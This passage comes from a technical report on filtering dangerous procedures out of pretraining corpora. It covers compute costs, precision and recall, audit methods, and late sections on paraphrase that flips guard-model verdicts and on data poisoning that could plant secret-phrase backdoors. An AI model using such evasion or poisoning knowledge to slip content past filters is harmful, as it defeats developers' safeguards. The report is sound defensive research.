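| Type of page | After extraction | After GPT-4.1's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials and how-to guides | 86.9% | 24.5% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 49.0% | 17.7% |
| Knowledge articles | 35.5% | 16.5% |
| Personal blogs | 34.5% | 14.3% |
| Non-fiction writing | 33.7% | 13.7% |
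| Academic writing | 29.2% | 16.3% |

If GPT-4.1's extractions were roughly right, procedures are common well beyond tutorials, and a filter that looked only at how-to pages would miss many of them. But the percentages show how often the model extracted procedures, not how accurately it did so. In a quality check, GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of the procedures in the resulting test set as reasonable ways to reach their goals. However, the same model had extracted and filtered those procedures, and the check can't detect any that the first stage missed.

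Another part of the project might help decide whether a reader could follow a page's instructions. Chang and colleagues trained a small model to look for critical failures, meaning omissions or errors serious enough to keep someone from reaching the goal. For example, one set of instructions for selling a share in an apartment failed because it left out a required 30-day wait. The model agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. It compares instructions with a known correct version, so a filter could use it only for procedures the developer already has on file.

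A language model has clear advantages over a role labeller as an extractor. It can recognise a "twelve-hour steep" as an action, read a table, and write "strain the coffee" where the page says only "strain". But it may also add things the page doesn't support. If a page mentions coffee grounds and cold water, the model might list the full recipe, which it learned elsewhere. A role labeller that tags the words of a sentence can mislabel them but can't invent a step. The developer could reduce the risk of invention by requiring the language model to quote the passage behind each step.

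Two lists of steps in ordinary prose can describe the same procedure in different words, so the developer would still need to match them using embeddings, another language model, or keys made from the steps. With keys, a person can see exactly which actions and materials matched, and the developer can search for a new procedure without processing the whole corpus again. But an index of dangerous procedures would need secure storage, because it would make them easier to find.

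The most promising index may therefore use both methods. A role labeller could process every page, and a language model could extract the steps again from pages with some matching keys, filling in the missing objects. The labeller's misses would limit the recall of this cascade. Requiring only one matching action would send the second half of the split recipe to the language model, because it contains the word "strain", but would also send many harmless recipes.

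## The cost of covering a whole corpus

Developers can run a role labeller, or a classifier without a word gate, on every page only if they can afford to. A small classifier can score a whole corpus for a few percent of the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on it. Having a language model write out the steps on every page could cost more than the training.

### Reading every token once

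To process one token, a model multiplies by each of its parameters about once and adds up the results. That makes two operations per parameter:

cost of reading = 2 × parameters × tokens

Training takes more computation because the algorithm must also calculate how to adjust each parameter. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens operations. O'Brien and colleagues measured a factor of about 8.32 instead of 6 in their runs, mainly because they saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. Their model had 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so one training run took about 3.14 × 10²² operations.

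They estimate that the whole filtering effort took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of training:

| Work | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting papers in other formats with a language model | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Labelling by a large language model | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Classifying escalated pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
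| Classifying escalated annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |

The first three rows make up 70% of the total and would stay the same for a corpus ten times as large. The accounts do not include the word list, which runs on ordinary processors.

### The price of dropping the word gate

Without the gate, the classifier would have to process all 550 billion tokens. It has 395 million parameters, so the formula gives 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1.4% of the training compute.

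The classifier compute in the table covers only the escalated documents, which were 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. At the same compute per document, running the classifier on every document would take 9.0 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 2.9% of training compute.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the escalated documents were longer than average, like those that C4's blocklist removed. If they were about twice the average length, the gap disappears and 1.4% is the better estimate. But some of the gap may come from work that the formula omits, such as padding short texts to a standard length. That work would apply to every page, which would support the higher estimate. Including preparation, the whole effort would take 2.0% to 3.5% of training without a gate, compared with 0.83% with one.

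Operation counts can understate the GPU time that filtering takes. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs). That is 2,880 GPU-hours, equal to 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours used for training. At the speed they reached in training, all the operations in the table would have taken only about 130 GPU-hours. The GPUs were probably idle much of the time, perhaps waiting for the word list to finish or for data to load. Removing the gate wouldn't multiply this idle time by twelve, but a badly organised run can take far more GPU time than calculated from the formula.

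To convert operations into dollars, a developer needs a chip's speed and hourly price. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic text, assumes its own jobs reached 20% of that peak. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a price of $0.59 an hour in October 2026 for two slower Nvidia chips, the A40 and the RTX A6000. Suppose an H100 costs a round $2 an hour. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* would then cost about $31,000, and dropping the gate would add between $1,000 and $2,300.

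Running the classifier on the other 375 million documents takes little extra computation. At this scale, saving computation is a weak reason to keep the gate, though a developer might still keep it to avoid false positives.

### How the share changes with model size

The classifier and the model process the same tokens, so the number of tokens cancels out of the comparison:

share of training = (2 × classifier parameters) / (8.32 × model parameters)

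For the 395-million-parameter classifier, this gives:

| Parameters in the trained model | Cost of classifying every token, as a share of training |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.5% |
| 6.86 billion | 1.4% |
| 70 billion | 0.14% |
| 400 billion | 0.02% |

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the compute. The developer can also spread the compute for processing the corpus over several models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotating a pretraining corpus took about three days on eight H100s, and that the same annotations can be used for models of any size.

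The formula also explains why Rathi and Radford didn't run their 9-billion-parameter labeller over the whole corpus. Labelling it would have taken more compute than training their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. The labeller needs 18 billion operations to read each token, while training that model takes about 10.8 billion per token.

A small classifier can be more accurate than a larger one. In Rathi and Radford's tests on web documents, a pair of models totalling 122 million parameters labelled medical tokens with an F1 score of 0.880, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which is more than three times the size. They had trained the small models on educational web pages, which probably suited the task. Running this pair over the *Deep Ignorance* corpus would take about 0.4% of the training compute.

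The absolute cost still grows with the corpus. *It's All Training* cites a figure of 7.2 × 10²³ operations for training Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens. At 20% of peak speed, this training would take about a million H100-hours. ModernBERT-Large could process the same number of tokens in about 17,000 H100-hours, or 35,000 if the higher *Deep Ignorance* estimate is right. At $2 an hour, the classifier would cost between $33,000 and $70,000, and the training about $2 million.

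### What labelling the web has cost

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a larger project that covered 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion web documents. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled every document by subject, type of page, difficulty and quality. The labelling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 AMD MI300X chips.

Essential AI also measured how fast other models could do the job. Dividing the number of documents by these speeds gives the cost of labelling the whole corpus:

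| Model and output | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 23.6 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, long output | 0.54 | 12.1 million |
| Qwen 32B, long output | 1.40 | 4.7 million |
| Qwen 0.5B, long output | 5.07 | 1.3 million |
| Qwen 32B, short output, no prompt | 6.30 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen 0.5B, short output, no prompt | 70.28 | 93,000 |
| Qwen 0.5B, scores only | 189.23 | 35,000 |

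Output length affects speed as much as model size does. The 32B model with short answers is faster than a model one sixty-fourth its size with long ones. Shortening the answers from 791 tokens to 51 made the small model ten times faster. In the last row, the model calculates scores directly without writing anything, as the *Deep Ignorance* classifier does. Most filters can use this design because they need only a score. It can also produce an embedding of each document for later use.

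The 32B model labelled 104.6 million documents to train the small model. At the measured speed, the labelling alone would take about 21,000 GPU-hours. After training, the small model's agreement with reference labels was within 3% of the 32B model's.

Essential AI has released the labels, so a developer whose corpus overlaps with this one could use them as a free first filter. For example, the developer could select every tutorial about food and drink for a cold-brew classifier to check. This filter would miss a recipe on a page with the wrong subject label.

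The project's results also show that a learned gate that uses little compute may save less than developers hope. Essential AI tested a FastText classifier on pages from 42 hand-checked mathematics websites. To find 98.5% of these pages, it had to keep 47.9% of the whole crawl, so a second stage would still have to read about half the corpus. Filtering by the 32B model's subject labels found 98.0% of the pages while keeping 0.5% of the crawl. Essential AI calls its FastText classifiers simple baselines, and better training would presumably help. Even so, if a small transformer can read the whole corpus using 1.6% as much compute as training, a gate that halves this saves only 0.8% of training compute.

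### Streaming or indexing

An embedding search can be streaming or indexed. In a streaming search, the developer stores embeddings of known procedures, compares the embedding of each passage in the corpus with them, and then discards it. In an indexed search, the developer keeps every passage's embedding so that later queries don't require reading the corpus again.

Running a model over the corpus takes most of the computing in either design. An encoder with 395 million parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to embed a passage of 256 tokens. Comparing the resulting 1,024 numbers with 10,000 stored examples takes 2 × 10⁷ operations, one ten-thousandth as many. The stored examples would fill about 20 megabytes. Embedding 15 trillion tokens and comparing the results with the stored examples would therefore take about 17,000 H100-hours, roughly the same as running a classifier of this size.

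An index needs much more storage:

- passages: 15 trillion tokens / 256 = 59 billion
- size of one embedding: 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes
- total: 59 billion × 2,048 bytes = 120 terabytes

This is about twice the size of the text, which takes roughly four bytes per token. Overlapping the passages by half to avoid splitting recipes would double it again.

Compression can reduce each embedding to 64 bytes and the total to 3.8 terabytes. One common method splits each embedding's 1,024 numbers into 64 groups and replaces each group with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 standard groups. This loses detail, so the program should use the compressed index only to find candidates, then embed those passages again for an exact comparison.

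An index is worth paying for only if the developer will run new queries later. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the uncompressed embeddings costs $2,400 a month. Rereading the corpus costs about $33,000, so the index saves money if the developer would otherwise reread the corpus more often than about once every fourteen months. Fast searches need more expensive storage, which would shorten this break-even period.

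A developer who is still building the filter will quite likely need new queries, since every missed recipe that a reviewer finds can become one. A developer who has settled on a list of queries and will filter only once can stream the corpus. A reasonable compromise is to index a random 1% of the corpus, which takes 1.2 terabytes, use it to learn how the wording varies, and stream the full corpus once the list is ready.

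Larger encoders need much more compute. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text with an 8-billion-parameter encoder in about two days on eight H100s, or 384 GPU-hours. Assuming four bytes per token, embedding 15 trillion tokens at the same speed would take about 89,000 GPU-hours. That speed implies that the chips ran at about three quarters of their peak, which is higher than O'Brien and colleagues managed in training. At 20% of peak, the job would take about 340,000 GPU-hours, a third of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B.

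### Labelling actions

The fastest role labeller that Youm and colleagues tested processed 11,289 sentences, averaging 26 tokens each, in 1.32 minutes on a B200, a newer Nvidia chip. At this speed, labelling 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours, slightly more than training Llama 3 8B took. Their most accurate version scored 1.3 F1 points higher but would take nearly six times as long.

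Better software could probably greatly reduce the H100-hours needed. The labeller has roughly 110 million parameters and makes three passes per sentence, so by the formula it should need about 14,000 H100-hours for the whole corpus. Its program sends the chip the verbs of only one sentence at a time, which leaves most of the chip's capacity unused. It handled about 143 sentences per second, while the older system in *Fast and Accurate End-to-End Span-based Semantic Role Labeling as Word-based Graph Parsing* (2021) handled about 250 on a far less powerful gaming card by processing many at once.

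At the same rate of about three verbs per sentence, the corpus would contain about 1.7 trillion actions. An index that stores an eight-byte key and an eight-byte page address for each action would need 27 terabytes. Storing each role separately, so that incomplete descriptions still match, would take several times as much space.

An index that keeps every word and its grammar is far larger. In *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from Common Crawl*, Panchenko, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) parsed 252 billion tokens in 110 hours on 341 ordinary processors at once. This kind of parser records which words are the subject and object of each verb, but not their semantic roles. The compressed text took up 0.68 terabytes, the compressed parses 2.6 terabytes and the search index about 15 terabytes. At the same rates, parsing 15 trillion tokens would take 2.2 million processor-hours, and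 the index would take up almost 900 terabytes. The researchers also dropped every sentence of more than 50 tokens, which would be risky in a filter.

Extracting actions with a language model takes much more compute. In *AutoSchemaKG*, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B to extract entities, events and the relations between them from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and web pages. This took 78,400 GPU-hours for 52.6 million chunks of at most 1,024 tokens. At that rate, even if every chunk was full, 15 trillion tokens would take about 22 million GPU-hours, more than twenty times as many as training the same model on the text. Reading the text once with the model would take a third as much compute as training, so nearly all the compute for extraction goes to writing the results and making several passes.

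Extracted events preserve most of what a page contains. Bai and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about web passages. It answered 97.3% correctly with the full passage, 94.9% with only the extracted events, and 76.8% with only the entities. Events seem to hold much of the information that a list of entities leaves out, although the questions didn't test whether someone could follow instructions from the extracted events.

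### A large model on every page

A developer can also pay a company to run a large model. *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025) gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 in May 2025, so reading a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) gives prices of $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and at least $3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading the same corpus would cost about $19 million with GPT-5 and at least $45 million with Claude.

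Output costs extra. GPT-5's output price was $10 per million tokens, so writing 51 tokens of labels for each of about 15 billion documents would add $7.5 million, and writing 791 tokens for each would add $117 million. The linguists' annotation pipeline cost about $104 for 17.4 million tokens, or $6 per million, nearly five times the input price. At that rate, processing the corpus would cost $89 million. Scaling up what Chang and colleagues paid to extract procedures from 980,000 web pages gives a similar figure, $86 million.

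These prices are affordable at the end of a cascade. If cheaper stages pass on 0.1% of the corpus, running GPT-5 on that portion would cost about $19,000 plus the cost of output. If an embedding search returns 100 passages for each of 10,000 known procedures, and comparing each passage with its procedure takes 1,000 tokens, the input would cost $1,250.

Human checks are expensive by comparison. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* assumes that an annotator earns €25 an hour and takes 2.5 minutes to read a news article, and that an expert earns €100 an hour. At those rates, reading a sample of 10,000 unflagged pages would cost about €10,400 with annotators and €42,000 with experts. Having annotators read only the hundred or so pages in the sample that a classifier flags would cost about €100, but they would not see any recipes the classifier missed.

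### Costs side by side

The table compares the methods for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The GPU-hours are for different chips, mostly H100s, so only large differences are meaningful. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about a million H100-hours.

| Method | Cost | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Ordinary processors only | Listed terms |
| Classifier behind a word gate | 1,400 to 2,900 GPU-hours | Context and meaning, but only on pages with listed terms |
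| Classifier on every page | 17,000 to 35,000 GPU-hours | Any wording similar in meaning to its training examples, within one chunk |
| Small model that writes subject and page-type labels | 56,000 GPU-hours | What a page is about and whether it is a tutorial |
| Embedding search, small encoder | 17,000 GPU-hours, plus 3.8 to 120 terabytes if indexed | Passages close to a known example |
| Embedding search, 8B encoder | 89,000 to 340,000 GPU-hours | The same, probably with fewer misses |
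| Role labelling | 1.1 million GPU-hours at measured speed, perhaps 14,000 with better software | Actions and participants stated in a sentence |
| 32B model that labels every page | 0.65 to 2.9 million GPU-hours | Whatever its instructions ask about the page |
| 8B model that extracts events | At least 22 million GPU-hours | Actions, participants and the relations between steps |
| GPT-5 on every page | $19 million plus output | Implied steps and missing objects too, within one page |

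## Labelling errors and the passages that slip through

Running a good classifier on every page is affordable, but the filter may still work poorly. Dangerous procedures are so rare that even an accurate classifier can flag a thousand harmless pages for each dangerous one, and the few dangerous pages it misses are very hard to find afterwards.

### Ten thousand recipes in a billion documents

Suppose that 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion contain a cold-brew recipe. A classifier flags 95% of the recipes and 1% of the harmless documents. It catches 9,500 recipes, misses 500, and removes about 10 million harmless documents:

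precision = 9,500 / (9,500 + 9,999,900) = 0.095%

On a test set with equal numbers of recipes and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. To reach even 50% precision on the corpus, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless document in 105,000, and it currently flags one in 100.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to rate documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). When its developers checked 975 documents rated 5, they found that only 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign. The false positives included domain-registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets. This low precision did little damage because the developers added written reflections to flagged documents instead of removing them. The audit included no documents rated below 3, so, as they point out, it can't show how many harmful documents the classifier rated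 too low.

A filter with 95% recall can also leave most procedures in the data, because popular procedures occur in many copies. Suppose the 10,000 documents are 100 copies each of 100 recipes, and the filter misses 5% of them at random. The chance that it removes every copy of a given recipe is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so nearly all the recipes survive, with five copies each on average. If the filter instead misses every copy of five unusual recipes and catches everything else, recall is still 95%, but only those five recipes survive.

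### What a recall of 98% measured

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist partly on web pages that it had already flagged, so none of those pages could count as a miss. Their counts show how adding these pages raised recall slightly, from 98.02% to 98.21%:

| | Papers and rewrites | Added web pages | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 1,027 | 10,809 |
| Flagged | 9,588 | 1,027 | 10,615 |
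| Recall | 98.02% | 100% | 98.21% |

The combined figure is 98.21% if the list caught every added target and the number of misses stayed at 194. As a second check, the reported precision implies that the list also flagged about 6,635 of the 6,637 harmless web pages, and rounding could explain the difference of two.

O'Brien and colleagues comment that the list probably filters the vast majority of target documents, but their test can't show this for web pages.

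A rough calculation shows how much is unknown. The Llama model labelled about 11% of the flagged web pages as targets. If that share holds for all 34.5 million flagged documents, about 3.8 million of them are targets. Recall then depends on how common targets are among the 375 million documents the list did not flag:

| Targets among unflagged documents | Targets missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 75,000 | 98% |
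| 1 in 500 | 750,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 50% |

The filtered models' low scores on dangerous questions make the last row unlikely, at least for the knowledge those questions cover, but don't clearly separate the first row from the second. Checking unflagged pages directly would have been feasible, since the Llama model had already labelled about 75,000 flagged ones. The same number of unflagged pages would contain about 15 targets in the first case and 150 in the second, although people would have to confirm any the model found.

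### When a test score picks the wrong filter

Chen and colleagues tested a prompted classifier that had the best F1 score on synthetic documents. But when they used it as a second step after the small fine-tuned classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

If the second step checked only pages that the first had flagged, it could only return some of them to the corpus. Even returning every page should only bring the model back to the unfiltered score. The model may have scored slightly higher than that by chance, or because of the documents that Chen and colleagues drew from a larger pool to replace the removed ones. Either way, the prompted classifier seems to have returned most of the pages that affected the score.

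The synthetic test was unlikely to reveal this, because its documents were all tidy answers to exam questions, with none of the spam and source code that the classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* misclassified.

F1 also depends on how common targets are. A classifier that catches 96% of targets and flags 4% of harmless pages has an F1 of 0.96 if half the pages are targets, but about 0.0005 if one page in 100,000 is.

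Test scores can be a better guide to how well a classifier will filter when the test pages come from the pretraining corpus. Rathi and Radford compared several token classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and those that scored higher in tests generally filtered better. One of their test sets consisted entirely of pages from the web collection they used for pretraining. But their target, medicine, is common in that collection, so the result may not hold for a rare target.

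### Flipped labels and second-hand labels

Rathi and Radford also measured how much labelling errors weaken a filter. They took the labels produced by their best token classifier, which was 89% accurate, and flipped each one with probability r. Some medical tokens then stayed in the training data and some harmless ones dropped out. The resulting error rate is:

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

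Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each flip rate, then measured how much more compute a model trained on filtered data needs than one trained on unfiltered data to predict medical text equally well. When the error rate was low, even a small increase in it made filtering much less effective. When it was high, further flips made little difference, presumably because filtering already had little effect.

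Random label flips spread errors evenly across the subject. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole kind of text, like the five unusual recipes above, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is better or worse than random errors. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that actively suppresses medical knowledge, also leaves the effect of missed subdomains unresolved.

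A developer who can't improve a classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing different shares of all tokens. More aggressive filtering moved models closer to the ideal of poor medical ability and good general ability, provided the models were large enough. Their explanation is that a low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and most of the other text, but leaves enough for a large model to learn what it needs. But aggressive filtering also made models worse at everything else.

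They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, given enough compute. But they tested only their best classifier, at different thresholds. A bad one might give some medical text its lowest scores, and then no practical threshold would remove it.

Rathi and Radford also tested how well a classifier learns from another model's imperfect labels. They trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model, then used its labels to train a stronger one with 224 million parameters. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one when trained on labels for tokens, but consistently did worse when trained on labels for whole documents.

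A likely reason is that each document supplies hundreds of token labels, whose errors can partly average out, but only one document label. If so, developers of document filters have more reason to check labels by hand or use training methods that tolerate wrong ones. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also learned partly from a language model's document labels, but that model was far larger than the classifier.

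### Short passages in documents that stay

A document filter can classify every document reasonably and still leave dangerous passages in the corpus. In Rathi and Radford's data, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. Their document classifier marked 18% as medical, so at least 19% of all documents were more than one-tenth medical but would stay in the corpus.

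Short passages may be enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents, some of which happened to quote a little French.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from a few missed samples. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their results don't rule this out for the much larger models companies now train.

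### Looking for what the filter missed

A developer can look for misses by reading a random sample of the pages the filter kept. If a share p of these pages contain dangerous procedures, the chance of finding none in n pages is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A developer who reads n pages and finds none can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

For rare text, this bound is nearly useless. In the billion-document example, a clean sample of 10,000 pages would show that p is below 0.03%, which still allows 297,000 missed recipes among the 990 million remaining documents. Since the filter caught 9,500, the developer could conclude only that its recall is above 3%. To show that no more than 500 recipes remain, the developer would need a clean sample of about 6 million pages, costing about €6 million at the annotator rates used earlier.

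Random sampling is more useful for a broad target. If one page in 500 covers the target subject, a sample of a few thousand pages would almost certainly include some of them. A developer can therefore rule out very poor recall fairly easily for a common subject, but not for a rare procedure.

**Sampling by score** makes better use of the readers' time. The developer sorts the kept pages by classifier score and reads a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Suppose the 500 missed recipes fall into three bands, and readers check 5,000 pages from each:

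| Classifier score | Pages | Missed recipes | Recipes readers would expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Middling | 10 million | 200 | 0.1 |
| Low | 980 million | 100 | 0.0005 |

Readers checked one page in 20 in the top band, so each recipe they found there represents 20. They found ten, which gives an estimate of 200 missed recipes, whereas a random sample of 15,000 pages would almost certainly have contained none. But the true number is 500, because the method misses recipes that the classifier labels as clearly harmless. These may well be the paraphrases and unusual formats that the developer most needs to know about.

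Sorting the pages by a different method, such as embedding search or an action index, could bring some of those to the top. Two methods also allow an estimate borrowed from counting wild animals, called capture-recapture:

total targets ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Using the overlap between two classifiers to estimate how many unsafe pages both missed assumes that their errors are independent, which they often aren't. Of every 1,000 unsafe pages in the test by Maini and colleagues, one classifier caught 775, the other caught 894, and both caught 715. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives an estimated total of 969 unsafe pages. Together the classifiers caught 954, so a developer would conclude that about 15 pages had escaped, when 46 had. The estimate is best treated as a minimum.

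**Planted test documents** avoid the problem of rarity, because the developer knows where they are. The developer trains the filter to remove a harmless procedure, such as making cold brew coffee, in the same way as the dangerous ones. Someone who hasn't seen the training examples then writes new versions of the recipe as forum posts, tables, lecture notes and passages in longer pages. The developer mixes these into the corpus, runs the filter, counts how many it removes, and takes out the rest before training the model.

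A thousand planted pages give a fairly precise result. If the filter removes 950 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on such pages is roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. It is harder to know how closely the planted pages match the real ones. Suppose the filter catches 98% of recipes in the usual wording and 60% of paraphrases. Its overall recall is 94% if a tenth of real recipes are paraphrases, but 79% if half are. The test also can't include a format that nobody thought of, and a filter that works on coffee may work less well on a subject with a more specialised vocabulary.

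Planting pages and sampling by score complement each other because planted pages show which known formats the filter handles badly, while sampling can find real pages in formats the developer didn't expect.

### The price of removing too much

False positives tend to resemble the target, so they often come from related subjects. The 10 million harmless documents removed in the example are only 1% of the corpus, and losing a random 1% would hardly matter. But if all 10 million came from a collection of 50 million documents about food and drink, the model would lose a fifth of its material on that subject.

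Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when an overly aggressive filter for weapons information mainly hurt their models' performance in chemistry and biology. Other false positives are harder to predict. Among other documents, the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed an article on a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier because it was trained only on English.

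These errors had little effect on broad tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with every combination of the word list alone and the two-stage filter, in the main training and in the final stage:

| Main training | Final stage | MMLU | Average of four general tests | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 44.9% | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| Word list | Word list | 43.2% | 55.5% | 58.3% |
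| Word list | Two stages | 44.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 43.9% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Two stages | Word list | 43.2% | 56.2% | 58.7% |

Three of the four filtered models have a higher average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of this advantage comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without LAMBADA, every filtered model's average is within a point of the unfiltered one's. Both models filtered with the word list alone in the final stage lost nearly two points on MMLU, which suggests that the classifier preserved some useful knowledge by letting more text through. But with only one model per row, differences this small could be due to chance.

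Filtering may also harm the model more than the tests show. For the model in the third row, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the final training stage with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They warn that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

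Evidence from image generators also suggests that filtering does little harm, as *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports no systematic loss of quality from removing unsafe images before training. It also reports that perfect recall did not eliminate unsafe outputs, since a model trained on no images labelled unsafe still had an unsafe output rate of 16.6% in one setting. It is unclear whether the same would happen with written procedures, because they depend on more precise knowledge.

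The case against heavy filtering may get stronger as computing power grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough compute, it is best not to filter for quality at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, learned better from four of the filtered versions than from the unfiltered sample, and this advantage showed no sign of reversing. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

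Mohri and colleagues then estimated that training on all of a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl would overtake training on the data kept by a standard set of filters at about 10^30 operations. That is some 2,000 times the amount they cite for today's largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

This is weak evidence against removing dangerous procedures. The filters they tested remove text that is repetitive, badly written or not in English, and they are judged by how well the model predicts ordinary text, whereas a developer who removes dangerous procedures wants the model to be worse at something. These quality filters also removed between half and 98% of the text, while a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate removes about 1%. Still, if large models can benefit from nearly any text, developers can't treat the harmless pages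 they remove as worthless.

The same experiments give more reason to worry about pages that a filter misses. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, and sufficiently large models still learned something useful from them. They suggest that a model can connect "France" with "Paris" when both words appear in the same jumbled sentence. A model would likewise connect coffee grounds with cold water after reading a jumbled recipe, but it would not learn the order of the steps. They also suggest that a large model can process bad text in separate parts of the network, without disturbing what it learns from good text. If that is right, training on billions of harmless pages won't stop a model from learning from the few dangerous ones that a filter misses.

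Dropping quality filters would also greatly increase the amount of text the hazard filter has to process. The strictest quality filter in the study reduces the 240-trillion-token collection to about 3.8 trillion tokens. At the speeds estimated earlier, ModernBERT-Large would need between 270,000 and 560,000 H100-hours to classify the whole collection, which would also contain much more of the spam that already causes false positives.

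## Deliberate rewording and knowledge spread over many texts

Planted test documents show how a filter handles the wordings its developer thought of, but other writers will use different ones. One explains cold brew in a forum post and another in Portuguese, both unaware that a filter exists. A few people may deliberately choose words that get a page past the filter. A model might also work out a procedure that no single page contains by combining information from many pages.

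### Who would disguise a text

Ordinary variation in wording doesn't depend on the filter, so a developer can estimate its effect by sampling. But a writer who wants a page to pass looks for the wording the filter handles worst, so average recall is a poor guide to how often the filter will catch that writer. Suppose a filter catches 95% of recipes in nine styles and 30% in a tenth. If the styles are equally common, its recall is 88.5% overall but only 30% against a writer who has discovered the tenth style.

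The most likely source of disguised text is probably people who post dangerous instructions on moderated websites, because they already have a reason to avoid the words moderators look for. Their pages could end up in a corpus even if they never thought about language models. Someone targeting the model has less to gain from planting a procedure, since they already have it and could paste it into a prompt, unless they want other users to get it. They would have more reason to plant a hidden behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests that contain a secret phrase.

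There is fairly good evidence that outsiders could plant text in pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open corpus. The estimate doesn't show that anyone has disguised a dangerous procedure to get it past a pretraining filter. Souly and colleagues also point out that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the text first and the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards.

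### How much paraphrase hurts a classifier

Most robustness figures come from tests of guard models, classifiers that check what users ask a chat model or what it answers. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on answers to prompts about hate speech. They used a small language model to paraphrase each answer and discard paraphrases it classified as changing the meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite label.

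Rewording flipped the verdict on 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model had confidently called unsafe, depending on the model, but on fewer than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. For a filter, mistaking harmful text for harmless is the worse kind of error, because the text stays in the data.

The figures probably overstate the problem for a single page, since an answer counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases flips. If each answer had ten paraphrases and flips were independent, a flip rate of 50% would mean that each paraphrase had only a 6.7% chance of flipping. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. On a standard sentence-similarity test, 36% of the pairs that the judging model accepted had human ratings below "very similar", though a stricter confidence cutoff reduces this error.

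Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer the same score, without any new human labels. When they used the average score as the target, the models became consistent partly by calling nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores worked better, cutting flip rates by about 58% on average and slightly raising accuracy for five of the six models.

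They also tested styles absent from this training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table gives flip rates for confidently unsafe answers.

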